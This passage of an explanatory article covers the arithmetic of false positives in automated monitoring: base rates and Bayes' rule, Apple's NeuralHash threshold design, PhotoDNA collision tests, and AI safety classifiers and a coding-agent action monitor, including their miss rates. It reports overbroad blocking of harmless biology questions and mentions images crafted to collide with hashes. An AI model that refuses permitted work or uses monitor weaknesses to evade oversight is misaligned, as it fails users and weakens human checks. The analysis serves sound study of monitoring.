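# Base rates, collisions and false accusations in the automated monitoring of AI systems

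## What automated monitors watch, and how their errors are counted

Companies that offer AI systems to the public mostly use software to check how people use them, because staff could never read all the traffic. A monitor is an automated system that examines content or activity and flags suspected violations of the law or the company's rules. Monitors at AI companies look for requests for help with weapons or hacking, planned violence, and sexual material involving children, among many other things. Few users do any of this and every monitor makes mistakes, so some people are flagged who have done nothing wrong. Older internet services had the same problem when they began to scan photos and messages for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and their experience is the longest record of large-scale automated monitoring.

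### One request and the places where it can raise a flag

In June 2026, the day after Anthropic announced its model Claude Fable 5, a writer asked it "What is protein?" The question moved the conversation to a less capable model, the writer reported in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Soon afterwards the same question got a normal answer. Anthropic later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because it feared the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

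Anthropic runs classifiers, which are models trained to sort content into permitted and suspect, on every request to Fable. According to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, they check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so a user can set off a flag with text that somebody else wrote. They also check the output and can block a response after the model has started to answer.

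Monitoring can also depend on an account's history. *Our Approach to User Safety* warns that Anthropic may temporarily apply more sensitive filters to people who repeatedly break its rules, and the safeguards for another model, Opus 5, take account of "account trust signals", so the same question may pass from one account and not from another. Some misuse is visible only across many interactions. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how Anthropic condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for signs of trouble across a whole account. Anthropic also looks for patterns across accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three rival laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and trained their own models on its answers.

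Finally, monitors can track the computing power a request uses. All four vendors in *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI while it is being used, record how many tokens (fragments of words) each request takes in and produces. The cloud company that rents out the machines has billing records, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds identity checks on customers and measurements of electricity. The experiments in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used power draw alone to separate the training of AI models from their everyday use, and both from non-AI work, with 97% accuracy on a single chip. These monitors register amounts and patterns but not words, so a question about protein would look like any other short question. A harmful question might too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*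 (2026) suggests that misuse may not always need enough computing to stand out.

### Matching and classification

Monitors that do read content use two techniques. One is matching, which compares each item with a list of known forbidden items. Possessing abuse images is a crime in many countries, so companies use lists of perceptual hashes instead of the pictures themselves. A perceptual hash is a short code that software computes from an image so that similar-looking images get the same or a close code. *Bugs in our pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) explains that the code stays the same or close when an image is re-encoded or resized, and with some methods when it is cropped or rotated. Clearinghouses such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States may lawfully keep the images, and they give companies the codes. The company hashes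 every upload and checks the result against the list.

Matching finds only images already on the list, or near copies of them. Its typical error is a collision, in which two images that look different have the same hash, or hashes close enough to count as a match. Collisions can happen by accident, and people can also make them deliberately.

Classification needs no list, so it can catch an image or a sentence that nobody has seen before. A developer trains a model on examples of forbidden and harmless content, the model gives each new item a score, and the monitor acts when the score passes a threshold. Abelson and colleagues consider this usually the best way to filter text. The monitor wrongly flags an innocent item when the item resembles forbidden ones in the features the model has learned to weigh. The score need not trigger a final decision by itself. Google's Content Safety API, which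 OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* lists among tools for developers, uses it to prioritize images for human review.

Fable's biology monitor is a classifier, and Anthropic has published an outline of how it built the classifier. Staff write rules, which they call a constitution, to separate permitted from restricted content, then develop training data from the rules and train a smaller model on it. They set the boundary to include a safety margin, a band of requests that the company blocks even though they are very likely harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules and narrowed the margin, and in its own tests biology-related fallbacks (switches to the weaker model) dropped by about 85%.

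AI companies use both techniques on uploaded images. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from a classifier for new material. OpenAI also matches uploads against known images and uses a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn to find unknown ones, according to its *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025).

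### Apple's design for scanning on the phone

This scanning normally happens on the company's servers. End-to-end encryption prevents this because the server then holds only scrambled data. Client-side scanning instead checks content on the user's device, before it is encrypted or uploaded. According to Abelson and colleagues, Apple was the first to propose a concrete design. In August 2021 it announced a plan to scan photos being uploaded to its storage service, iCloud Photos, and later dropped the plan amid objections that governments could use the system to search for other material.

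In its security review, Apple (2021) promised that its list would contain only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations, under different governments, had submitted independently, so that no single state could add pictures of its choice. Every iPhone in the world would carry the same encrypted copy of the list.

While uploading a photo to iCloud, the phone would compute its hash with an algorithm called NeuralHash. According to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021), a black-and-white or slightly cropped copy would produce the same hash as the original. The phone would then compare the hash with the encrypted list, using a cryptographic procedure that kept the phone from learning whether there was a match. The phone would seal the result and a reduced version of the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher" and upload it with the photo.

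Apple's servers could not open any voucher until the account had passed a threshold number of matches. This relied on threshold secret sharing. In Apple's example, a secret is split into a thousand shares with a threshold of ten, so any ten shares rebuild it while nine reveal nothing. Phones would also send some dummy vouchers to stop the servers from counting matches below the threshold. Apple expected to start with a threshold of 30 matches, which it chose to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

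Once an account exceeded the threshold, the servers would open the matching vouchers and check the reduced pictures with a second, independent hash. Apple added this step to catch images that somebody had altered to collide with NeuralHash. Pictures that also matched the second hash would go to human reviewers. The reviewers would have no original for comparison, because Apple could not lawfully hold one, and would judge only whether the pictures showed child abuse. If so, they would disable the account and report it to NCMEC, which works with the police. The user could appeal to get the account back.

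Monitoring of an AI service often follows the same steps as image scanning: an automatic check on everything, human review, then a ban and a report, sometimes to the same clearinghouse. Image scanning has been in use longer, so researchers, police forces and courts have had time to find its errors. That record applies directly to AI companies that match uploaded images against hash lists.

Most of what an AI service monitors, though, is new text on the company's own servers, and no fixed list of forbidden items exists for it, so errors are harder to identify. Apple tested NeuralHash by comparing 100 million photographs that were not CSAM with NCMEC's hashes. It found three false matches, each of which a person could confirm by looking. Whether a question about toxins is a violation is harder to settle, because the answer depends on who is asking and on rules that the company can rewrite,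 as Anthropic did in August. Europol, the EU's police agency, scans for some 5,000 words connected with drugs and guns, and Abelson and colleagues expect that the same method on everyone's phone would flag journalists, novelists and hunters. Today's classifiers use far more context than a word list does, but they also act immediately. Apple's plan had no automatic reporting and required human review before any penalty, whereas the writer who asked about protein lost access to the better model without any human review.

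### Counting the errors

Take an invented service that handles 100,000 requests in a day, 100 of them real violations, and suppose its monitor performs as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The base rate is the share of monitored requests that are violations, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of violations that the monitor flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The ten it misses are false negatives. A false positive is an innocent request that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent requests that it flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are violations, here 90 of 1,089, or a little over 8%.

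People often confuse the last two figures. This monitor has a false positive rate of 1%, and yet about 92% of its flags are wrong. Overall accuracy is no help, since the monitor sorts 99% of requests correctly and a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) makes the same warning and gives the formula that ties the quantities together. With base rate p, sensitivity S and false positive rate F,

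precision = (p × S) / (p × S + (1 − p) × F).

Precision thus depends on the setting as well as the monitor. In a laboratory test with 100 violations and 100 innocent requests, the same monitor would flag 90 violations and one innocent request, for a precision of about 99%. For this reason *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that watch the behaviour of AI systems, reports precision at a stated base rate that matches expected use.

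An error rate also needs a unit. Apple's figures of three false matches in 100 million images and one in a trillion accounts describe the same system. On an AI service, the unit may be a request, a session or an account, and someone who sends 50 requests a day faces the per-request risk of a false flag 50 times a day.

What the company counts as a violation matters just as much. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen the vaccine is meant to stop, and its classifier restricts such dual-use work (work that could serve good or harmful ends) no matter who asks. Blocking a vaccine researcher is a correct flag if "violation" means a request on a restricted topic, but a false positive if it means an attempt to do harm. A company that uses the first definition can therefore publish a low error rate while turning away many honest people.

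### From a log entry to a police visit

How much harm a false positive does depends on how the company responds to the flag. The mildest response is to log it, which the user doesn't notice, although the data may stay on file. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic required everyone who used Fable 5 to accept that it would keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. A logged flag can also count against the user later, since OpenAI considers "past or repeat violations" when it chooses a penalty, according to its page *Transparency & content moderation*.

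A refusal leaves the user without an answer, and a fallback gives them a worse one from a weaker model. After a fallback, Claude stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the original message can trigger the monitor again. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any answer appears, including some about biology, so an innocent user may pay for a request that was blocked by mistake. Professional biologists lose more, because the company advises against using Fable for biology research at all.

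Businesses that build on Claude receive warnings based on the number of violations across their whole account, according to Anthropic's *Trust and Safety Warnings and Appeals*, so false flags on a few of their customers can count against all of them. A ban takes away the service and whatever work depended on it. At OpenAI, trained staff review flagged accounts in context and users can appeal, but after a ban the company may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

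OpenAI bans accounts immediately for CSAM, so a user may get no warning. It also reports every instance to NCMEC, a clearinghouse that reviews the reports and passes them to the police. These reports may include the content itself and information about the user. If a company later finds that it made a mistake, it can restore the account, but it cannot take back what investigators have learned about the user.

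The most serious outcome for an innocent person is a police visit, which can follow a clearinghouse report or a referral, meaning a company's own decision to report a user to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It keeps the criteria flexible because a dangerous user may never state a target, a means or a time. This flexibility helps catch real threats but also allows more false alarms. A stricter reading can miss real threats. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of the person later responsible for the Tumbler Ridge attack in Canada, but judged at the time that the case did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

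## The arithmetic of searching for rare offences

In the invented service described earlier, one request in a thousand was a violation and about 92% of the monitor's flags were wrong. Offences that could lead to a police visit are far rarer. Abelson and colleagues point out that both hash matching and classification produce false positives. A monitor looking for a rarer offence therefore finds fewer offenders but flags about as many innocent people as before.

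### Bayes' rule and the intrusion alarm

A developer can measure how often a monitor flags known violations. Whoever has to act on a flag needs the reverse, the chance that a flagged case is a violation. Bayes' rule gets from one to the other:

P(violation | flag) = P(violation) × P(flag | violation) / P(flag).

The bar means "given". In the symbols used earlier, P(violation) is p and P(flag | violation) is S. Flags come either from real violations, which contribute p × S to P(flag), or from innocent cases, which contribute (1 − p) × F. Substituting the sum of the two for P(flag) in the rule gives the precision formula from the previous section.

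The rule is quicker to use with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that a case is a violation by S/F, the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate. With a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, it multiplies them by 99. Odds of one to a million then become 99 to a million, or about 1 in 10,000, so the flagged case is still very unlikely to be a violation.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this arithmetic to software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, a result Axelsson admits finding surprising. People who ignore the base rate when estimating such a probability commit what psychologists call the base-rate fallacy.

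Axelsson then imagines a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them break-ins. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, the detector raises about one false alarm a day, so if it catches both break-ins, two thirds of its alarms are real. Lowering the sensitivity to 70% reduces that share only to 58%. Raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000, which still sounds low, produces 100 false alarms a day and reduces the share to 2%. The false positive rate therefore matters far more than the sensitivity, and Axelsson recommends judging it against the number of break-ins expected rather than the number of events logged.

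Few detectors of the time were good enough. In the published tests, those that learned a network's normal behaviour and flagged departures from it had false positive rates at least ten times too high. Some that looked for the signatures of known attacks, much as hash matching looks for known images, came close to the target.

Axelsson also worried about the people who answer the alarms, because studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. Axelsson did not expect the problem to ease over time, since computers would log more and more events while break-ins were unlikely to increase as fast.

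### A billion users and a thousand attackers

Suppose an AI service has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, both counted per user. It flags 990 of the planners and about a million innocent people, so roughly one flagged person in a thousand is planning violence. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add ten true flags, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 500,000 false ones. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate, for half the flags to be right.

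The company could also raise precision by watching fewer people, because the choice of whom to scan sets the base rate. Wilde (2026) makes this point about proposed EU rules on scanning private messages in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*. Wilde reports that cybercrime prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia tested research classifiers on seized material and found false positive rates of 5 to 7%. Those rates may be tolerable on a suspect's hard drive. If one image in ten there were illegal, a classifier with a 6% false positive rate and 95% sensitivity would produce flags that were correct about 64% of the time. On the messages of a whole population, with one illegal image in a million, only about one flag in 63,000 would be correct.

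A second check works on the same principle, because it examines a group in which the first check has already raised the base rate from one in a million to one in a thousand. Give it a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and add a third check just like it:

| | Planning violence | Innocent | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 0.0001% |
| Flagged by the first check | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
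| Still flagged after the second | about 940 | about 10,000 | 8.6% |
| Still flagged after a third | about 893 | about 100 | 90% |

Each check misses some real cases, 107 of the 1,000 in total, but together the checks cut the number of innocent people under suspicion from a million to a hundred.

The table assumes that the checks make their mistakes independently. The second check must wrongly flag only 1% of the innocent people whom the first check flagged, and these are difficult cases, such as crime novelists, people quoting song lyrics and teenagers making bad jokes. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all million innocent people stay flagged. If it repeats only a tenth of those mistakes and wrongly flags 1% of the other 900,000 people, about 109,000 innocent people remain flagged instead of 10,000, and precision falls from 8.6% to under 0.9%.

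A human reviewer who has only the information the software had may repeat its mistake, for instance because nothing in the message shows that it belongs to a novel. The blog post *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* (Educated Guesswork) describes a related problem with Apple's second image hash, which had to be secret as well as independent because an attacker who knew both hashes could try to make one picture that matched both.

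*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on how independent real checks are. It describes an Anthropic system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity and takes very little compute, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores. The probe's scores agreed less closely with the larger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with the larger classifier stopped more attacks. But the researchers measured this agreement on attempts to get past the safeguards, so it mainly shows that the two miss different attacks, not whether they wrongly flag the same innocent users, such as chemistry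 students. The probe did flag harmless scientific requests more often, which suggests that the traffic it passes on contains a higher share of them than average.

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a monitor decides which of the assistant's actions may go ahead without the user's approval. According to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's figures, the monitor's second stage cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real actions, but raised the share of overeager actions that the monitor missed from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 examples, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In a test with 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the second stage raised the share missed from 1.8% to 5.7%.

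Asking people to approve everything also has a drawback. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users who have to click "approve" repeatedly stop paying close attention. Axelsson similarly feared that network staff would learn to ignore their alarms.

### Requests, sessions and people

The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe flagged 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on live traffic. Since hardly any queries are real attacks, nearly all of these flags could be false. If each request independently has a 0.05% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of 100-request sessions are interrupted at least once (1 − 0.9995^100). Someone who sends ten requests a day has about an 84% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

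Real requests are not independent, because people return to the same subjects. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of requests from the one user in a hundred who works in a particular field, and none from anyone else. The average is still 0.05% per request. Only about 1% of 100-request sessions would now be interrupted, but the specialists would almost never finish one without interruption. The average rate alone therefore can't distinguish a monitor that occasionally interrupts everyone from one that makes the service unusable for a few people.

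Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reports that an earlier version of Anthropic's system refused an extra 0.38% of 5,000 test conversations, or about 19. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with their new system's rate of 0.05%, which is less than a seventh as high but counts queries rather than conversations. At 0.05% per query, a conversation of eight independent queries would have a 0.4% chance of a refusal, so the change of unit alone could account for the gap. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, their own implementation of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the newer system's rate was about a third lower. Most of the newer system's gains were in needing less computation and resisting attacks better.

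Longer observation raises sensitivity as well. A monitor that catches 5% of an offender's messages will have flagged about 64% of offenders after 20 messages each, if each message has an independent chance of being caught. Axelsson noted that this complicates testing, because someone has to decide how much data a detector may examine before an intrusion counts as missed.

### How Apple arrived at 30 matches

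Apple had to convert an error rate per photo into a rate per account. It had measured three errors in 100 million photos, but assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times worse, and a photo library larger than any customer's. With a threshold of 30, this was meant to keep the risk to an account below one in a trillion. Apple did not publish the library size it assumed. Educated Guesswork noted that it can be calculated from the other figures, but did not do the calculation.

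With an error rate of one in a million, a library of N photos contains on average m = N / 1,000,000 false matches. If the matches are independent, the number in a given library follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events:

P(exactly k false matches) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Adding this up for every k from 30 upwards gives the chance that an innocent account reaches the threshold. The total stays below one in a trillion as long as m is under about 5.8, that is, for libraries of up to 5.8 million photos. A threshold of 29 would be enough only up to about 5.4 million. Apple's choice therefore fits an assumed library of between 5 and 6 million photos. For a library of 5.5 million, the chance of a false flag falls very steeply as the threshold rises:

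| Matches needed | Chance of wrongly flagging the account |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5.4% |
| 20 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in 3 trillion |

Forsyth (2021), in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, a review that Apple published, relied on this effect. Apple could make the rate of false alerts as low as it liked by setting the threshold high enough. But someone who stores 20 known abuse images never reaches the threshold. Forsyth expected the system to catch people who kept many such images.

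Most users would have had far more protection than the target required, again assuming independence. For a library of 50,000 photos, the error rate per photo could have been more than 100 times higher than Apple's cautious assumption before the risk reached one in a trillion.

The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that photos match independently. People take bursts of nearly identical pictures, which are likely to have the same or close hashes. Suppose the 5.5 million photos came in bursts of ten, and that either every photo in a burst matches or none does. Three matching bursts would then reach the threshold. The library holds 550,000 bursts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of matching, so the risk of three or more matches is about 1.8%, or one in 54 instead of one in 3 trillion. With bursts of 30, a single matching burst would reach the threshold, and even a library of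 10,000 photos would have a risk of about one in 3,000.

These are extreme cases, since real hashes often give near-duplicates different values, and a false match would still have to pass Apple's second hash and human reviewers before it was reported. But errors do cluster by subject. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, found accidental NeuralHash collisions among photos of faces and none in a set of images without people. The risk to an account therefore depends on what its owner photographs, and a parent's thousands of pictures of the same child are far from the random sample that the formula assumes. The formula also doesn't account for someone who makes 30 colliding pictures on purpose.

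### How much testing a claimed rate needs

These calculations are only as reliable as the error rates used in them. Global Village Space reported a warning from scientists that scanning WhatsApp's roughly 140 billion daily messages would produce millions of false alarms a day even at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That rate would produce 140 million a day. Apple measured a much lower rate for photo matching, three errors in 100 million. Open Privacy's *Revisiting First Impressions* quotes a figure of about 4.5 billion photos sent on WhatsApp each day in 2017, which at Apple's rate would produce about 135 false matches a day.

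The Canadian Centre for Child Protection objected to a similar letter from academics, saying that its own expertise was "not theoretical, it is applied". It has used many of the criticised tools for more than ten years and says that they have led to the removal of millions of images and videos. That is good evidence that the tools find real abuse material, but it does not establish the false positive rate, which depends on how many innocent pictures the tools also flagged.

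A tester needs a very large sample to show that an error rate is very low. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n. A tester who has seen no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n.

The European Commission has put the false positive rate of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's widely used image-matching tool, at no more than one in 50 billion. To support that figure by direct testing, a tester would have to run about 150 billion innocent images without a single false match. That is about as many photos as were sent on WhatsApp in 33 days at the 2017 rate. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel traced the figure to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, who helped to create PhotoDNA, but found no explanation in the report of how he reached it. The same figure appears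 in a list of requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008, before the tool existed, so it may have been a design goal that people later repeated as a measurement.

Here too, it matters whether the error rate is per photo or per comparison. A scanner compares each photo with every hash on a list, and NCMEC alone has shared more than nine million hashes, according to Wilde. If a photo had a one in 50 billion chance of falsely matching any particular hash, it would have about a one in 5,600 chance of falsely matching something on the list. The 2008 requirement is worded per image, but outsiders can't check whether the later estimate is also per image because its method hasn't been published.

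Apple's evidence was better, but uneven. It found three errors in 100 million photos, which puts the 95% upper bound at about eight in 100 million, well below the one in a million it assumed as a worst case. Apple also tested about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults, a more worrying category, and found no false matches. By the rule above, that shows only that the rate is below six in a million, a bound six times higher than Apple's worst case. Open Privacy complained at the time that the sample was small for a service of iCloud's size and that outsiders knew almost nothing about which photos were in it.

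The difficulty is even greater for new material. Wilde argues that nobody can assemble a representative sample of abuse images that nobody has yet identified, so the law should not demand scanning for them as though the scanning's accuracy were known. This argument is stronger for sensitivity than for false positives. A company can estimate its false positive rate by having people label a random sample of ordinary traffic, and its precision by having them check the flags. But to find out what it misses, it would have to search the unflagged traffic. If one item in a million were a violation, reviewers would have to look through about 100 million items to find a hundred.

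### What each kind of error costs

A precision of 8.6% may be far too low for one response and more than enough for another. Let q be the probability that a particular case is a violation, C_FP the cost of acting against an innocent person, and C_FN the cost of leaving a real violation alone. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FP, and doing nothing has an expected cost of q × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when

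q > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

Suppose that moving an innocent user to a weaker model does 1 unit of harm, sending the police to an innocent person's home does 1,000, and missing a real attacker does 10,000. Moving a user to the weaker model is then justified when the probability that they are an attacker is above about 0.01%, and a police referral only when it is above about 9%. Among the billion users, someone flagged by the first check has a 0.1% probability of being an attacker, which is high enough for the weaker model but far too low for a referral. The probability rises to 8.6% after the second check, still slightly too low for a referral, and to 90% after the third. A company that uses one threshold for both responses must either skip mild precautions or send the police to many innocent people.

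The rule requires a probability, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. Developers often train classifiers on about equal numbers of violations and harmless examples. A score of 0.99 from such a classifier means, at best, that the case would have a 99% chance of being a violation if half of all cases were violations. If only one case in a million is a violation, the same evidence gives a probability of about one in 10,000.

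Waiting for more evidence is another option. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the dilemma that acting on every alarm is expensive, while ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, and analyses "waiting-time policies" as a response. By Bayes' rule, a second flag on the same person in the billion-user example would raise the probability that they are an offender from 0.1% to nearly 50%, if it were independent of the first. But a second flag on the same novelist's next chapter is not independent. Waiting also gives a real attacker more time.

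The cost rule can also justify a monitor whose flags are almost always wrong. Suppose one request in a billion comes from somebody who would use the answer to carry out a biological attack that causes $10 billion in losses. A monitor with 99% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate flags about ten million innocent requests for every real one. If each needless fallback wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the total is $10 million, against an expected saving of $9.9 billion. Reasoning of this kind can support a decision like Anthropic's to block almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5.

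The saving, however, assumes that every such request would lead to an attack and that a fallback would prevent it. Some would-be attackers would fail in the laboratory anyway, and others would find the answer elsewhere. If the fallback prevented an attack in only one case in a thousand, the expected saving would be $9.9 million and the monitor would no longer pay for itself. The one-dollar cost of a false alarm is also a guess, and it is too low for a vaccine researcher who loses weeks of work. If the assumed cost of a catastrophe is large enough, the rule leads to blocking every request, and the monitor no longer separates dangerous requests from harmless ones.

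The argument also does not apply to harsher responses. If a mistaken police visit costs $10,000, visits to ten million innocent people would cost $100 billion, ten times the damage from the attack. The police could not make that many visits, and officers who had found nothing at thousands of addresses would probably not take the next one seriously.

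## Laboratory tests of accidental matches in image scanning

Most published error rates for image scanners come from the organisations that build or use them. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, published an independent test of Apple's NeuralHash and Microsoft's PhotoDNA at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. NCMEC and hundreds of technology companies use PhotoDNA. The researchers ran both programs on ordinary photographs, rather than pictures designed to fool the software, and looked for different pictures with matching hashes.

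### How the test worked

NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn a picture into 96 bits, and the researchers counted two pictures as a match only if all 96 agreed. PhotoDNA is older and uses no machine learning. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm, but Steinebach (2024) reconstructed its likely steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*. The software shrinks the picture to a grey square of 26 by 26 pixels and divides it into 36 overlapping blocks. For each block it records four numbers that measure how sharply the brightness rises and falls, horizontally and vertically. The hash is therefore 144 numbers, each between 0 and 255.

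Even light editing usually changes some of these numbers, so PhotoDNA needs a measure of how close two hashes are. The usual measure is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Two pictures match if the distance is below a threshold. Farid explains in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* that a higher threshold catches more altered copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses. Steinebach had recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested both ends of that range.

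The researchers hashed the faces in CelebA, a public set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the same number of pictures without people. The face set contained at least 4,629 duplicates and near-duplicates, such as the same photo with a different colour filter or two shots in almost the same pose, and matches between these were correct. When the researchers could not decide whether two matching pictures were alike, they counted the match as correct.

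| | NeuralHash | PhotoDNA, threshold 150 | PhotoDNA, threshold 175 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions, pictures without people | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Collisions, faces | 12 | 1 | 32 |
| Faces hashed before the first collision | about 70,000 (2^16.1) | about 130,000 (2^17) | about 25,000 (2^14.6) |
| Near-duplicates missed | 64.7% | 24.1% | 17.8% |

Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all their results and was looking for solutions. The researchers were still talking to Microsoft, but confirmed that the PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use.

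In December 2022, Apple cancelled its plan to scan photos, but around the end of 2023 it put a new version of NeuralHash on Mac computers without explanation. That version also produced 12 collisions among the faces.

### The birthday problem

A 96-bit hash can take 2^96 values, or about 8 followed by 28 zeros. Two pictures with the same hash are still easier to find than one might expect from such a large number, because a search for collisions compares every picture with every other, and the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of pictures. In the birthday problem, for example, a group of only 23 people forms 253 pairs, so the chance that two share a birthday is slightly more than half.

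N pictures form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so if all hash values are equally likely, the first collision tends to appear after roughly the square root of the number of possible values. For 96-bit hashes, that is 2^48, or about 280 trillion pictures. With NeuralHash, the first collision appeared about four billion times sooner.

The 202,599 faces form about 20.5 billion pairs, so twelve collisions amount to one per 1.7 billion pairs. An ideal 96-bit hash would almost certainly have produced none.

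### Why 96 bits behave like 31

One reason for the shortfall is bias. Each bit of a good hash should be 1 for about half of all pictures. In a sample of 30,000 pictures without people, every NeuralHash bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range. A bit that is 1 for 80% of faces will agree in 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) instead of 50%, so it does less to tell faces apart. If the bits were biased but independent, and p_i is the share of pictures for which bit i is 1, the chance that two hashes agree completely would be the product over all 96 bits:

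P(same hash) = ∏ (p_i² + (1 − p_i)²).

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel put the measured biases into this formula and calculated that the first collision among faces should come after about 2^43.5 (12 trillion) pictures. That number is still so large that bias explains only a small part of the problem.

Most of the effect comes from correlation between bits. If two bits always have the same value, the second adds no information. Two independent, unbiased bits should agree about half the time. Among faces, 14% of bit pairs agreed less than 40% or more than 60% of the time, compared with 0.2% for pictures without people.

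The researchers express the combined effect as an effective hash length, which is the length of an ideal hash, with unbiased and independent bits, that would produce as many collisions as they observed. NeuralHash produced one collision per 1.7 billion pairs of these faces. An ideal hash with 1.7 billion possible values, or about 2^30.7, would collide at the same rate, so NeuralHash's 96-bit hash has an effective length of about 31 bits on these faces. A longer hash does not necessarily produce fewer accidental matches. PhotoDNA's 144 numbers take up 1,152 bits, but its effective length is 34.2 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29.2 at 175.

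Twelve collisions are too few to test whether this model predicts the number of collisions in larger sets. The researchers therefore repeated the count using only 56 of the 96 bits, chosen at random, and found many more collisions. The number grew with the size of the set much as the birthday formula predicts.

The effective length depends on the pictures as well as the software. Offenders sometimes blur faces in abuse images to hide who they are, so the researchers also tested blurred versions of the photos. Heavily blurring the whole picture reduced NeuralHash's effective length to 26 bits and raised collisions from 12 to 270. In two cases, five different pictures had the same hash. When they blurred only the face, there were six collisions, but NeuralHash missed 77% of the near-duplicates.

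By the rule of three from the previous section, finding no collisions in 20.5 billion pairs of pictures without people shows only that the rate is below about one in 7 billion. That limit is just four times lower than the rate for faces. Dwyer (2021), in *ImageNet contains naturally occurring NeuralHash collisions*, had already run a larger test on a big public collection of photographs of many subjects. According to a passage quoted in Hugo Hacker News' *ImageNet contains naturally occurring Apple NeuralHash collisions* (2021), that test found two collisions among 1.43 million pictures. This is about one in 500 billion pairs, some 300 times rarer than among the celebrity faces. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel were therefore not the first to find accidental NeuralHash collisions, although their paper states that they were.

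### From a set of photos to a list of hashes

The paper's most alarming numbers are its estimates for larger sets. For unblurred faces, NeuralHash's estimated false positive rate is 0.06% with a million pictures, 0.55% with 10 million and 5.46% with 100 million. For PhotoDNA at a threshold of 175, the estimate is 16.1% with 100 million. A reader could easily conclude that a service with 100 million photos would wrongly flag millions of them.

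But these percentages are the share of pictures that collide with any other picture in the same set. With an effective length of n bits and a set of N pictures, the formula is

share = 1 − (1 − 2^(−n))^(N − 1).

The share rises with N because each new picture gives all the others one more chance to collide. A scanner compares users' photos with a fixed list instead of with each other, and the chance that an innocent photo matches at least one of L listed hashes is

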